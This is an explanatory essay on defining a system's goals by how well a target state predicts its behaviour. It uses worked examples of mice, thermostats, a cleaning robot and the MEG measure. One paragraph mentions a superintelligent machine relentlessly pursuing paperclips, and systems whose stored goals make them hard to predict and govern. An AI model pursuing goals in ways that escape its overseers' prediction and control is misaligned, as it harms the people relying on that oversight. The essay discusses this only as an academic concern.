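# Defining Goals by How Well They Predict a System's Behaviour

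## What does it mean to define a goal by what it predicts?

A goal, in the sense relevant to philosophy, biology and computer science, is a state of the world that a system works to bring about or maintain. Almost everyone agrees that people have goals. Whether a bee, an oak or a thermostat has them depends on what it means to have a goal, and people disagree about that. Under one definition, the predictive definition, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular state, called the target state.

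Researchers have linked goals to prediction in different ways. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It discussed predictions made by the system itself, as when a cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse will be, but did not define purpose by how well an observer can predict the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put prediction at the centre in *Intentional Systems* (1971), though for beliefs and desires together. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent that has both. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit version for goals alone. It calls a decision goal-directed to the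 extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises something, and turns this into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

### The definition and its parts

Under this definition, a target state is a system's goal in a given environment to the extent that we can predict the system's behaviour better by assuming it pursues that state than by using a baseline predictor, which is a hypothesis that mentions no goal.

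A system is anything an observer can distinguish from its surroundings, and its environment is everything outside it that interacts with it. Behaviour, in the broad sense used by Rosenblueth and colleagues, is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They deliberately left out the thing's internal organisation. The predictive definition of a goal also leaves it out, so two systems that would behave alike in every situation have the same goals, whatever is inside them.

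The target state is usually a set of states. *Where do goals come from?* (2014), a paper on how artificial systems might develop their own goals, describes a goal as an "equivalence set" of world states, because some variables are irrelevant to it. A mouse that reaches the cheese has reached the same target whether its fur is wet or dry. Targets also differ in when they must hold. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, separates achievement goals, which must hold at the end, from maintenance goals, which must hold throughout.

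To suppose that a system pursues a state is to suppose that it tends to take the available actions that make the state more likely or keep it in place. The system doesn't have to want the state or picture it, but its actions must make a difference. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. By this test, a mouse cannot have the sunrise as a goal, however reliably the sun comes up, because nothing the mouse does affects it.

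In the simplest case that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, an observer who assumes that the cheese is its goal can predict every turn correctly. An observer who guesses without this hypothesis will be right half the time. If the mouse heads for the cheese only four times in five, the hypothesis still helps, but less, so by this definition the mouse has the goal to a lesser degree. The definition depends on how well the hypothesis would predict the mouse's behaviour, whether or not anyone makes the predictions.

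### Four examples

A mouse is an easy case for attributing a goal. Dennett imagined one that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, and remarked that we know which way it will go without knowing anything about maze experiments. Hardly anyone feels that "the mouse wants the cheese" is a figure of speech.

A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm again. Its target is a maintenance goal, unlike the mouse's achievement goal. If we assume that it aims to keep the room at 20 degrees, we can easily predict what the switch will do when someone opens a window. People readily say that the thermostat is "trying" to keep the room warm, but many would take the word back if pressed. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) was willing to talk about what the thermostat believes and desires, but he also called it a "degenerate"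 case.

People readily say that a chess program plays to win, but they are much less sure that it cares about winning. Assuming that it plays to win is still useful. Dennett observed that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict by tracing the instructions, so a human opponent did better to work out which move was best given the aims of chess. The accuracy of the predictions also depends on which goal we attribute to the program. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero values its queen because queens tend to help it win, but it will give the queen up when the sacrifice wins the game. If we assume that its goal is to protect its queen, we will predict most of its moves but get some of the most interesting ones wrong. We can predict those correctly by assuming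 that it plays to win.

A pendulum is an awkward case for this definition. After a push, it swings in shrinking arcs until it hangs still at its lowest point, wherever it started. Assuming that it pursues the lowest point therefore always correctly predicts where it will end up, yet we have a firm intuition that it has no goal at all.

Petersen thinks these intuitions are clear only at the extremes, where people have values and Jupiter's Great Red Spot has none, with bees, amoebas and robot vacuum cleaners as problem cases in between. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) is more suspicious of them, citing psychological studies which suggest that humans, from a young age, tend to see purpose where there is none. If he is right, a theory's conflict with our intuitions about thermostats is only weak evidence against it. The intuition that a pendulum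 has no goal is more reliable, because people hold it despite this bias.

### Goals and their neighbours

Goals are easily confused with several other things, including functions. A function is what a trait or part is for. On the standard "selected-effect" view, this is the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait in earlier generations. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experiments with artificial lamps can establish, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha replies that the benefit is probably something else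 that goes along with light, such as escape from predators, but the distinction between goal and function still holds. The lamp experiment is also a simple predictive test. Under the lamp, light no longer varies with whatever benefit it normally accompanies, and the plankton move where the light hypothesis predicts they will.

An end result is where a process stops. Okasha recounts that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel added a special condition to his theory of goal-directedness to exclude a marble that rolls down the side of a bowl and comes to rest at the base. The pendulum is the same kind of case. A defender of the predictive definition has to exclude both by appealing to the baseline predictor, because ordinary mechanics already gives the marble's whole path and supposing a goal does not improve the prediction. Whether that is true, and for which observers, is one of the hardest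 questions the definition faces.

A designer's purpose is also distinct from a goal in this predictive sense. A clock's designer wanted it to tell the time, but Rosenblueth and colleagues refused to call its movement purposeful because it doesn't tend towards a final condition. They also held that a gun has no intrinsic goal, although people use guns for definite purposes. Their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. The difference matters if an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it fires the boiler when the room is hot. The manufacturer's purpose hasn't changed, but the hypothesis that the device holds the room at 20 degrees now gives the wrong prediction every time, so on the predictive definition the device no longer has that goal.

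The last related concept is the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system supposedly favours. Any target state can be written as a utility function. For example, MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. But not every utility function corresponds to a single target state, because a utility function can rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. It is also possible, for any behaviour, to write a utility function that scores exactly that behaviour highest. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a problem that every measure of goal-directedness has to avoid, and they avoid it by defining the function over something other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. So a utility function that fits what a system did isn't evidence that the system has a goal unless the function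 also helps predict the system's behaviour.

### Two readings

The definition so far can be read in two ways. On one reading, which we can call evidential, successful prediction is how we find out that a system has a goal, but something else makes it true that it has one. On the constitutive reading, having the goal is nothing more than behaving as the hypothesis predicts.

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved inner program guides it. Nagel objected that nobody inspects the program before judging that a salmon is heading for its home stream. Okasha replies that this may well be true, but that Nagel confuses how we tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it goal-directed, which was the subject of Mayr's claim.

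Dennett's position on this point changed. In 1971 he insisted that his definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them explains and predicts what the systems do. This is even weaker than the evidential reading, since it doesn't treat the predictions as evidence of anything further. Ten years later Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is to being a true believer". Some objected that this makes belief depend on the observer. He answered that observers are free to choose whether to predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but that whether this strategy would succeed is perfectly objective.

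The bolder view has some merit. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers them all. We can see what they have in common only by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. If that pattern is real, the goal is arguably just as real. The argument is much weaker for a thermostat, because one short mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

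MacDermott and colleagues give a definition with the constitutive form, but when they discuss its limits, they advise reading a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A low score might only mean that the experimenter measured the wrong thing, as when a mouse looking for warmth is tested for whether it seeks cheese.

Many of the standard objections apply only to the constitutive reading, on which being well predicted by a goal is all it takes to have one. Suppose that attributing a goal to a pendulum predicts its motion well. Someone who treats prediction as evidence can call this a false alarm, like a fever without an infection, but someone who holds the constitutive reading must accept that the pendulum has a goal or find a flaw in the prediction. The readings also differ when several goals predict equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness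 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. On the evidential reading, we may not know yet, but on the constitutive reading, there is nothing left to know if the candidates tie on every possible test. The choice of reading also affects objections from inner structure and consciousness. If something behaves like a mouse but lacks these, its behaviour is misleading evidence of a goal on the evidential reading, while on the constitutive reading it really does seek cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness reveal only how well a formal model fits a system, which a supporter of the evidential reading could largely accept.

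Other difficulties affect both readings. A hypothesis can predict well in the environment where someone tested it and fail in the next one, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Its success in the first environment is then poor evidence of a goal and also a poor way to define one.

The evidential reading is safer, but strictly speaking it is not a definition. Anyone who adopts it still has to explain what the predictions are evidence of.

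### What else a goal might be

Rival theories give different accounts of what makes a state a system's goal. On teleological accounts, a state is a system's goal because selection favoured the system's ancestors for reaching it, or because reaching it is good for the system. Other theories ground goals in beliefs and desires, or in mental states more generally. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), for example, defines having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that orients behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. A less demanding theory requires only an inner representation, which is a state inside the system that stands for the target and helps to guide what the system does. Okasha considers this the most promising way to keep goals an objective feature of nature, and if it fails he would conclude that we project them. On the strictest view,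 only conscious beings have goals in the full sense, and everything else merely behaves as if it had them.

The choice of definition determines which things have goals. If goals require a history of natural selection, a mouse has them and a chess program does not, unless a designer's or trainer's choices can stand in for selection. If goals require an inner representation, whether a machine has them depends on how it works. *Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes simple learning systems that map each situation directly to an action and still drive their environment towards a certain state, without explicitly representing that state. Such a system has a goal under the predictive definition but not under a strict representational theory.

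Whether a system really has a goal may not matter for some practical purposes. Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine that behaved as though it valued paperclips above everything would be no less dangerous if philosophers denied that it valued anything. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* instead treats the difference as important. It proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from systems with a mechanism that stores one, because systems that robustly encode preferred states can become hard to predict and govern. The two positions are still close, since Petersen's machine is dangerous because of what it will go on doing, and a stored goal matters largely because it bears on what a system will do in untested circumstances.

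People disagree just as widely about which living things have goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that beliefs and desires require language, so if goals require beliefs and desires, no animals other than humans have goals. By contrast, Okasha cites writers who credit plants with intelligence and single cells with knowledge of their surroundings. An insect flying towards a light has a goal by the standards of Mayr and Nagel, but many researchers in animal cognition treat the same flight as a standard example of behaviour without a goal.

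## How can a target state predict what a system will do?

An astronomer predicts where a planet will be next year by working forward from where it is now. Someone who predicts by goals starts instead from the target state, often without knowing how the system will get there.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explains that he could not foresee Garry Kasparov's next chess move. He could only look for the best move with his own modest skill, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change which moves he expects. It changes how he expects the game to end, because he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. This prediction can turn out wrong, since the vast number of possible final positions that are wins for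 Kasparov still leaves out a vast number that are not.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is sure it will reach the airport, and he would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. He has to assume that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. Only the first assumption is about a goal, while the other two are about competence. A target state therefore predicts an outcome only together with an assumption about competence, which matters a good deal when systems fail.

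The goal does narrow down the likely steps a little. Kasparov won't give away his queen for nothing, and a driver heading for the airport is unlikely to circle the same block three times.

A target state can predict what a system will do even if the system has no mind. Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, uses the example of a car's cruise control. A sensor measures the car's speed, a comparator works out how far this is from the speed the driver has set, and an effector opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference. The device detects only the speed, not hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer. If the car is doing 70 miles an hour and the driver has set 65, the throttle closes until the car slows to 65. Because the device holds the car at that speed, a passenger can work out that 130 miles will take two hours, but not how much fuel the trip will use, since the flow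 of fuel has to change with every slope and gust to keep the speed the same.

### Feedback and compensation

Cruise control works by negative feedback, on which Rosenblueth and colleagues based their account of purpose. The idea came from wartime work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think that systems behave purposefully by reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

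In negative feedback, the system's distance from its goal at a given moment controls what it does next. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the incoming signal and doesn't correct errors.) Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. They contrasted it with a snake's strike at a frog, which has a goal but is probably too fast for the snake's eyes to guide, so the snake misses if the frog jumps in time.

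They also described how feedback can go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing wider each time until it misses the light. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings wider as it gets closer, and the water spills.

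In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define the pattern without mentioning a mechanism, and called it directive correlation. For example, when a gun tracks an aircraft, the aircraft's course at one moment affects both where the aircraft will be a little later and, through the tracking equipment, where the gun will point. Only some pairings of aircraft position and gun angle lead to a hit. The two are directively correlated with respect to a hit if every course in some range would have produced one of those pairings. More generally, a response and a circumstance are directively correlated with respect to a later outcome when both depend on an earlier variable and would have matched in the way the outcome requires for every value in some range that the variable might have taken. A lucky shot doesn't qualify, because it would have missed if the aircraft had taken another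 course.

The philosopher of science R. B. Braithwaite, writing in 1953, was interested in rats in mazes and homing torpedoes, which seem to pursue goals without any conscious intention. *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (Salmon, 1989) explains the two features that Braithwaite picked out. Plasticity is having more than one way to reach the goal, as when a rat takes another route to the food after someone blocks the usual one. Variancy is the range of conditions in which the system can reach the goal. A torpedo's variancy includes many, but not all, sea states and evasive turns by the ship.

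Ernest Nagel used "plasticity" to mean that a system can reach a target state by different routes or from different starting points. He added persistence, which means continuing towards the state, or returning to it, after a disturbance. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, the rates at which they do this change until the water content is close to 90 per cent again.

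Nagel's formal definition, from 1961, follows the same steps. It starts with a system in its target state and a change to one part that would, on its own, take the system out of that state. The system is "directively organised" if its other parts then change so as to keep it in the state or bring it back. The more such changes it can make up for, the more directively organised it is. The best-known objection is that a pendulum seems to meet this definition too.

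These definitions describe a pattern of success, whereas the philosopher Charles Taylor wanted a law that would explain each piece of behaviour. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he held that behaviour is directed to a goal if it occurs because the situation is one in which the goal requires it. For example, a rat turns left when the food is to the left and right when it is to the right. The two turns are different movements, and different sights and smells may set them off, but each is the turn the rat needs to make to reach the food. Anyone can use such a law to predict what a system will do by working out what the target state requires in the current situation. The law is less helpful when several actions would do equally well, because it then predicts only that one of them will occur. Taylor also cared whether such laws are basic for animals or follow from underlying mechanical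 laws, but the predictions are the same either way.

### Targets and basins

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a later version in terms from dynamical systems theory. An optimising system tends to evolve from any state in a large set (the basin of attraction) towards a smaller set (the target configuration set), even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a few walls overnight, the builders put them up again and still end up with the same house. By contrast, if someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while all the balls are in motion, they will probably come to rest somewhere else.

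Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. Someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running, and it will still arrive at 1.414 if the new guess is in the basin of attraction, the set of guesses that lead to that target. This basin excludes some numbers that the computer can store, although Flint includes them all. The program stops at once if the guess is zero, and it settles on minus 1.414 if the guess is minus one. With the step size in Flint's code, any guess above about 22 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last. Flint stresses that every basin has an edge, and a prediction based on the target is reliable only inside the basin.

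This isn't quite a definition of having a goal, because Flint applies it to the builders, the bricks and the site together, without first separating the thing that pursues the target from the thing it works on. It also covers trees, which Flint does not count as goal-directed agents, and even a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, though only weakly. If we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with far more. For example, the robot can move the ball over a barrier across the slope. Flint compares such systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be. He also asks how small a change would give a system a new target. Altering a little of the robot's memory would be enough, but no tiny change would make the ball on its own roll to a different place.

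Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), uses an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches much the same outcome from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is presumably one of its goals. This tests plasticity but not how the agent responds when someone interferes halfway.

### A robot and its dock

A small calculation shows how much a target state can predict. Suppose a cleaning robot works on an eight-by-eight floor of 64 squares, and an observer wants to predict where it will stop. A standard penalty for a prediction is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the observer gave to what happened. An observer who has no idea gives every square a probability of 1/64 and gets a penalty of 6 bits wherever the robot stops, because it takes six halvings to get from 64 squares to one.

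A second observer supposes that the robot's target is its charging dock. This observer gives 95% to the dock's square and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining 63 squares, which get about 0.08% each. When the robot docks, the cost is log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. When it stops anywhere else, the cost is about 10.3 bits, which is worse than for the observer who knew nothing. If the robot docks 95% of the time, the average cost is:

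0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 10.3 ≈ 0.59 bits

The dock hypothesis therefore saves about 5.4 bits on each run. It would do badly if the robot stopped on squares at random, because the second observer would then need about 10.1 bits a run. The two observers need the same number of bits when the robot docks about 42% of the time.

The hypothesis does not specify which route the robot will take. If the robot starts in the corner opposite the dock and moves only along rows and columns, there are 3,432 shortest routes, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect one over another.

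But the 5.4-bit improvement is relative to an observer who knows nothing, and someone who has watched the robot for a week knows more than that. Suppose the dock has always been on square 12. A third observer has noticed only that the robot stops on square 12, and gives that square a probability of 95%. This observer predicts exactly as well as the second without supposing any goal. Another hundred runs would not distinguish the two, but a single run with the dock moved to square 40 would. The table shows each observer's loss in bits.

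| What the observer supposes | Dock on 12, robot stops on 12 | Dock on 40, robot stops on 40 | Dock on 40, robot stops on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The robot heads for its dock | 0.07 | 0.07 | 10.3 |
| The robot stops on square 12 | 0.07 | 10.3 | 0.07 |

If the robot is found on square 40, that single run multiplies the odds of the dock hypothesis over the square-12 hypothesis by about 1,200.

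Blocking the usual route tests a different rival explanation, that the robot repeats a fixed series of movements that happens to end at the dock. With a box in the way, the same movements would not get it there. Watching the robot repeat the trip under unchanged conditions is a weak test, because a goal and a habit would lead to the same behaviour. A disturbance is a strong test if the two would lead to different behaviour and the robot could overcome it. If the dock were completely walled off, we would learn little about what the robot was pursuing.

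The observer must name the target before the run because, as *Defining optimization* points out, one can always claim afterwards that a system was aiming for exactly what happened. Even when the target is named in advance, the system may reach it by luck. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed to measure how small a share of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good as the one achieved. If only the dock counts as success, that share is one square in 64 for a single docking, whether or not it happened by luck. Flint contrasts this with his own definition, which depends on whether the system would still reach the target after a disturbance.

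A robot that wanders at random and stops when it bumps into the dock is harder to classify. Given enough time, it will end up at the dock from any starting square, even if someone has moved the dock or blocked a route. The target state predicts the robot's last square very well but hardly predicts its turns. Whether the robot has the goal therefore depends on whether the definition is about predicting outcomes or the actions that lead to them. Yudkowsky's measure is based on outcomes, while MacDermott and colleagues score predictions of the system's decisions.

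### Why the future doesn't cause the behaviour

Explaining the robot's left turn by the dock it will reach in a minute can seem to put the cause after the effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply this. They left causes out of their own definition and pointed out that a purposeful system can be as deterministic as any other.

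The cruise control moves the throttle according to the difference between the car's current speed and a stored setting. Cziko holds that living things work in the same way, except that their settings come from inside. Salmon gives the example of his trip to an Italian grocery for fresh pasta. He went because he already wanted pasta and believed that the shop was a good place to find it. The explanation would be just as good if the pasta had sold out, so it doesn't depend on a future purchase causing the trip. Charles Taylor's law doesn't need a future cause either, because it is already true of the maze that the rat must turn left to reach the food.

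The observer reasons from the end state back to the behaviour, but this does not imply that the end state causes the behaviour. An astronomer can likewise work out the date of an ancient eclipse from where the sun and moon are today, even though their positions today did not cause the eclipse.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

The sold-out pasta points to a harder problem for anyone who defines goals by behaviour, which is how to identify a goal that the system never reaches. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat doesn't reach its target state, so an observer has no success to record, and if there is no mouse, no signal from one can guide the cat. Richard Taylor also raised the problem of missing goals in his dispute with the cyberneticists, which he had opened with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of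 Purposefulness*. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes Scheffler's dilemma. If a system must succeed to have a goal, the cat has none. If it needn't succeed, the cat's crouching seems to fit many goals, such as catching a mouse or catching a bird.

One reply is to consider what the cat would do if a mouse came out. The cat would pounce, and it would give chase if the mouse ran. Scheffler answers that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there to get cream. Tugby adds a case in which the test misses the cat's actual goal. Suppose the owner would offer the cat salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget the mouse. Then the cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, although it is waiting to catch one. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with simpler properties. A wire can be live even if a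 safety device would cut the power the instant anything touched it.

Adding the condition "if nothing got in the way" does not repair the prediction that the cat would catch the mouse. Nobody could list everything that might get in the way, and if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the catch, the prediction becomes trivial, because it amounts to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

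The predictive definition handles this better than its predecessors because it allows predictions to fail sometimes. Tugby mentions a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. Similarly, the cat would pounce on a mouse in most cases, and the salmon is an exception that makes the mouse hypothesis slightly less accurate. The drawback is that someone has to decide which cases to include. For example, the hypothesis would be inaccurate in a house where the owner always has salmon ready.

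Under this definition, the cat's crouch is also evidence of its goal. We should expect a cat that is after a mouse to be at the hole, still, quiet and facing the opening, and one that is after cream to be in the kitchen. Charles Taylor's law gives the same answer, since catching a mouse may require waiting at a hole and getting cream does not. The bowl of cream shows only that the cat has another goal that could take over. An experimenter could also plug the hole, or remove the smell of mice, and see whether the cat leaves, and none of these tests requires a mouse.

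The same reply works for systems that try and fail. The patient with the shaking hand may never get the water to the mouth, but assuming this goal helps us predict which way the hand will move next, because each swing corrects the last. If Yudkowsky's friend were hopeless with directions, a passenger who knew this would stop counting on catching the flight but would still expect the friend to follow the signs to the airport. Even an impossible goal can help us predict behaviour. No alchemist could turn lead into gold in a furnace, but we can predict much of what an alchemist will buy and heat by assuming that goal.

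These cases are awkward for MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which rules out goals that the system cannot affect. In a house without mice, nothing the cat does makes catching one more likely, so under a strict reading of the measure, the cat cannot have that goal. One possible fix is to score the cat across a range of houses, some with mice. Another is to score it against the world as the cat takes it to be, but that makes the definition depend on something like belief.

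Tugby discusses a bird of prey, invented by the philosopher Douglas Ehring, that always misses slightly, so it usually wounds its prey without killing it. The goal of wounding predicts this result better than the goal of killing. What the bird does next may settle which goal it has, since a bird that strikes a wounded animal again is behaving as though a wound were not enough. If it never struck again in any circumstances, and nothing else in its behaviour pointed to killing, then on the constitutive reading its goal would be to wound. On the evidential reading, it might still be trying to kill, and its behaviour would be misleading evidence.

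Other philosophers answer Scheffler by saying that the cat has a representation of a mouse, which fixes its goal whether or not there is a mouse in the hole. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could have representations. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is a power, a real property of the system that explains why the cat would pounce but is not the same as the fact that it would. The cat could then have its goal even if the owner's salmon would always distract it. An observer could learn about such a power only from its effects, so this proposal suits the evidential reading, and successful predictions would be evidence of the power.

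## How can the predictive value of a goal be measured?

To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, we need a way to turn the goal into a probability for each action, and it has to work for systems that often fail. Knowing that the cleaning robot is trying to reach its dock isn't enough for an observer to be 95% confident that it will head there, because a clumsy robot and a reliable one could both be trying to reach the dock.

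MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to do this. They start from a causal model, a diagram showing how variables affect one another. In the corridor, the cheese's position affects which way the mouse turns, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese. The observer picks one variable to treat as a decision (the mouse's turn) and adds a utility function that depends on an outcome (getting the cheese). The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, so the observer doesn't have to find it inside the animal.

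The observer next works out how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. MacDermott and colleagues consider policies at every level of success the mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. They measure success by expected utility, the utility the mouse would get on average. If the observer considered only the perfect policy, which always heads for the cheese, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis.

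Many policies can reach the same level of success. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by turning towards it in 80% of trials on each side. It could also always succeed when the cheese is on the left and fail 40% of the time when it is on the right. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy that reaches it, which here is 80% on each side. They are following the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures randomness, and the principle is to make only the assumptions we have a reason to make when predicting something. If we assume only that the mouse is after cheese and gets it 80% of the time, we have no reason to expect it to do better on the left.

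The observer scores each of these policies against what the mouse actually does, keeps the best score, and subtracts the score for guessing at random:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* is one of the most-random policies, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is the situation it is in, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The natural logarithm gives the score in nats. One bit, the unit used for the cleaning robot, is about 0.69 nats.

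### The rationality parameter

For a single decision, all the most-random policies have the same form:

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *U*(*d*′, *s*))

*U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *d* in situation *s*, and the sum in the denominator covers every available action *d*′. The rationality parameter, *β*, sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. When *β* is zero, every action is equally likely. As *β* grows, the probability of taking the best action rises towards one. When *β* is negative, worse actions are more likely.

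Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model policy then heads for the cheese with probability e^*β* / (e^*β* + e^−*β*). This equals 0.8 when e^2*β* = 4, so the best *β* is ln 2. On average, the log probability that this policy gives to the mouse's turn is:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing at random gives ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best *β* is infinite, every prediction is certain and correct, and the MEG is 0.69 nats.

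The 80% mouse therefore gets only about 28% of the perfect mouse's score. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A single trial with this mouse provides little evidence, typically multiplying the odds by about 1.2. Twenty independent trials would typically multiply them by about 47.

### A mouse that avoids cheese

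A mouse that turns away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 nats. The best *β* is now minus ln 2, and the model again assigns 80% probability to the mouse's usual choice. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the same as one that always finds it.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese 80% of the time is not wandering at random. For anyone who dislikes the result, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, which would give the avoiding mouse a score of −0.19.

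A different repair, which they don't adopt, would be to rule out negative values of *β*. For the avoiding mouse, the observer would then do best by setting *β* to zero and guessing at random, so the mouse would score zero for wanting cheese but still score 0.19 for wanting to avoid it. This version is closer to the predictive definition, because supposing that a mouse pursues cheese doesn't help anyone predict that it will run away from it. The unsigned score is enough to show whether a mouse's behaviour is organised around cheese, but identifying the mouse's goal also requires the sign of *β*.

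### Scale, limits and influence

The numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. If we gave the mouse +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, we would describe the same preferences, so a good measure should give the same score. MEG does, because the best *β* halves. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by the same nonzero number.

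This measure adapts an existing method called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer what a system might be optimising from its behaviour. People often use that method with the utilities put directly into the formula and *β* fixed at 1. Whether the 80% mouse seemed to have a goal would then depend on the choice of units. With utilities of ±1, the model's predictions would beat chance by about 0.17 nats, but with utilities of ±2 they would be so overconfident that they did about 0.12 nats worse than chance.

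The result about multiplying also holds when the multiplier is negative, so the mouse that avoids cheese gets the same score as the one that seeks it. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that standard utility theory is stricter: under von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem, two utility functions are equivalent only if the multiplier is positive, since a negative one reverses every preference.

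MEG can never be below zero, because random choice is always one of the policies the observer may use. Its upper limit is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision, so a mouse that makes ten left-or-right turns can score up to 6.9 nats, against 0.69 for one turn. Longer tasks give a system more opportunity to show a goal, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare. A system reaches the upper limit if its policy is the only best or only worst one. If several routes to the cheese are equally good, the goal doesn't predict which one the mouse will take, so a mouse that gets there every time can still score below the maximum.

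The formula gives a score of zero to an outcome the system cannot affect, because every policy then earns the same expected utility. With only one level of success to consider, the most random policy at that level chooses completely at random, so it predicts no better than random guessing.

### Finding the score in longer tasks

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the model policy by working backwards from the last decision, assuming that later choices will be as imperfect as the present one. They then raise *β* if the real system gets more utility than the model, and lower it if the real system gets less. They stop when the two get the same utility, which always finds the best prediction because the score has a single peak.

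The observer can use a record of the system's actions in place of its policy, but must also be able to try other policies in the environment or a simulation of it.

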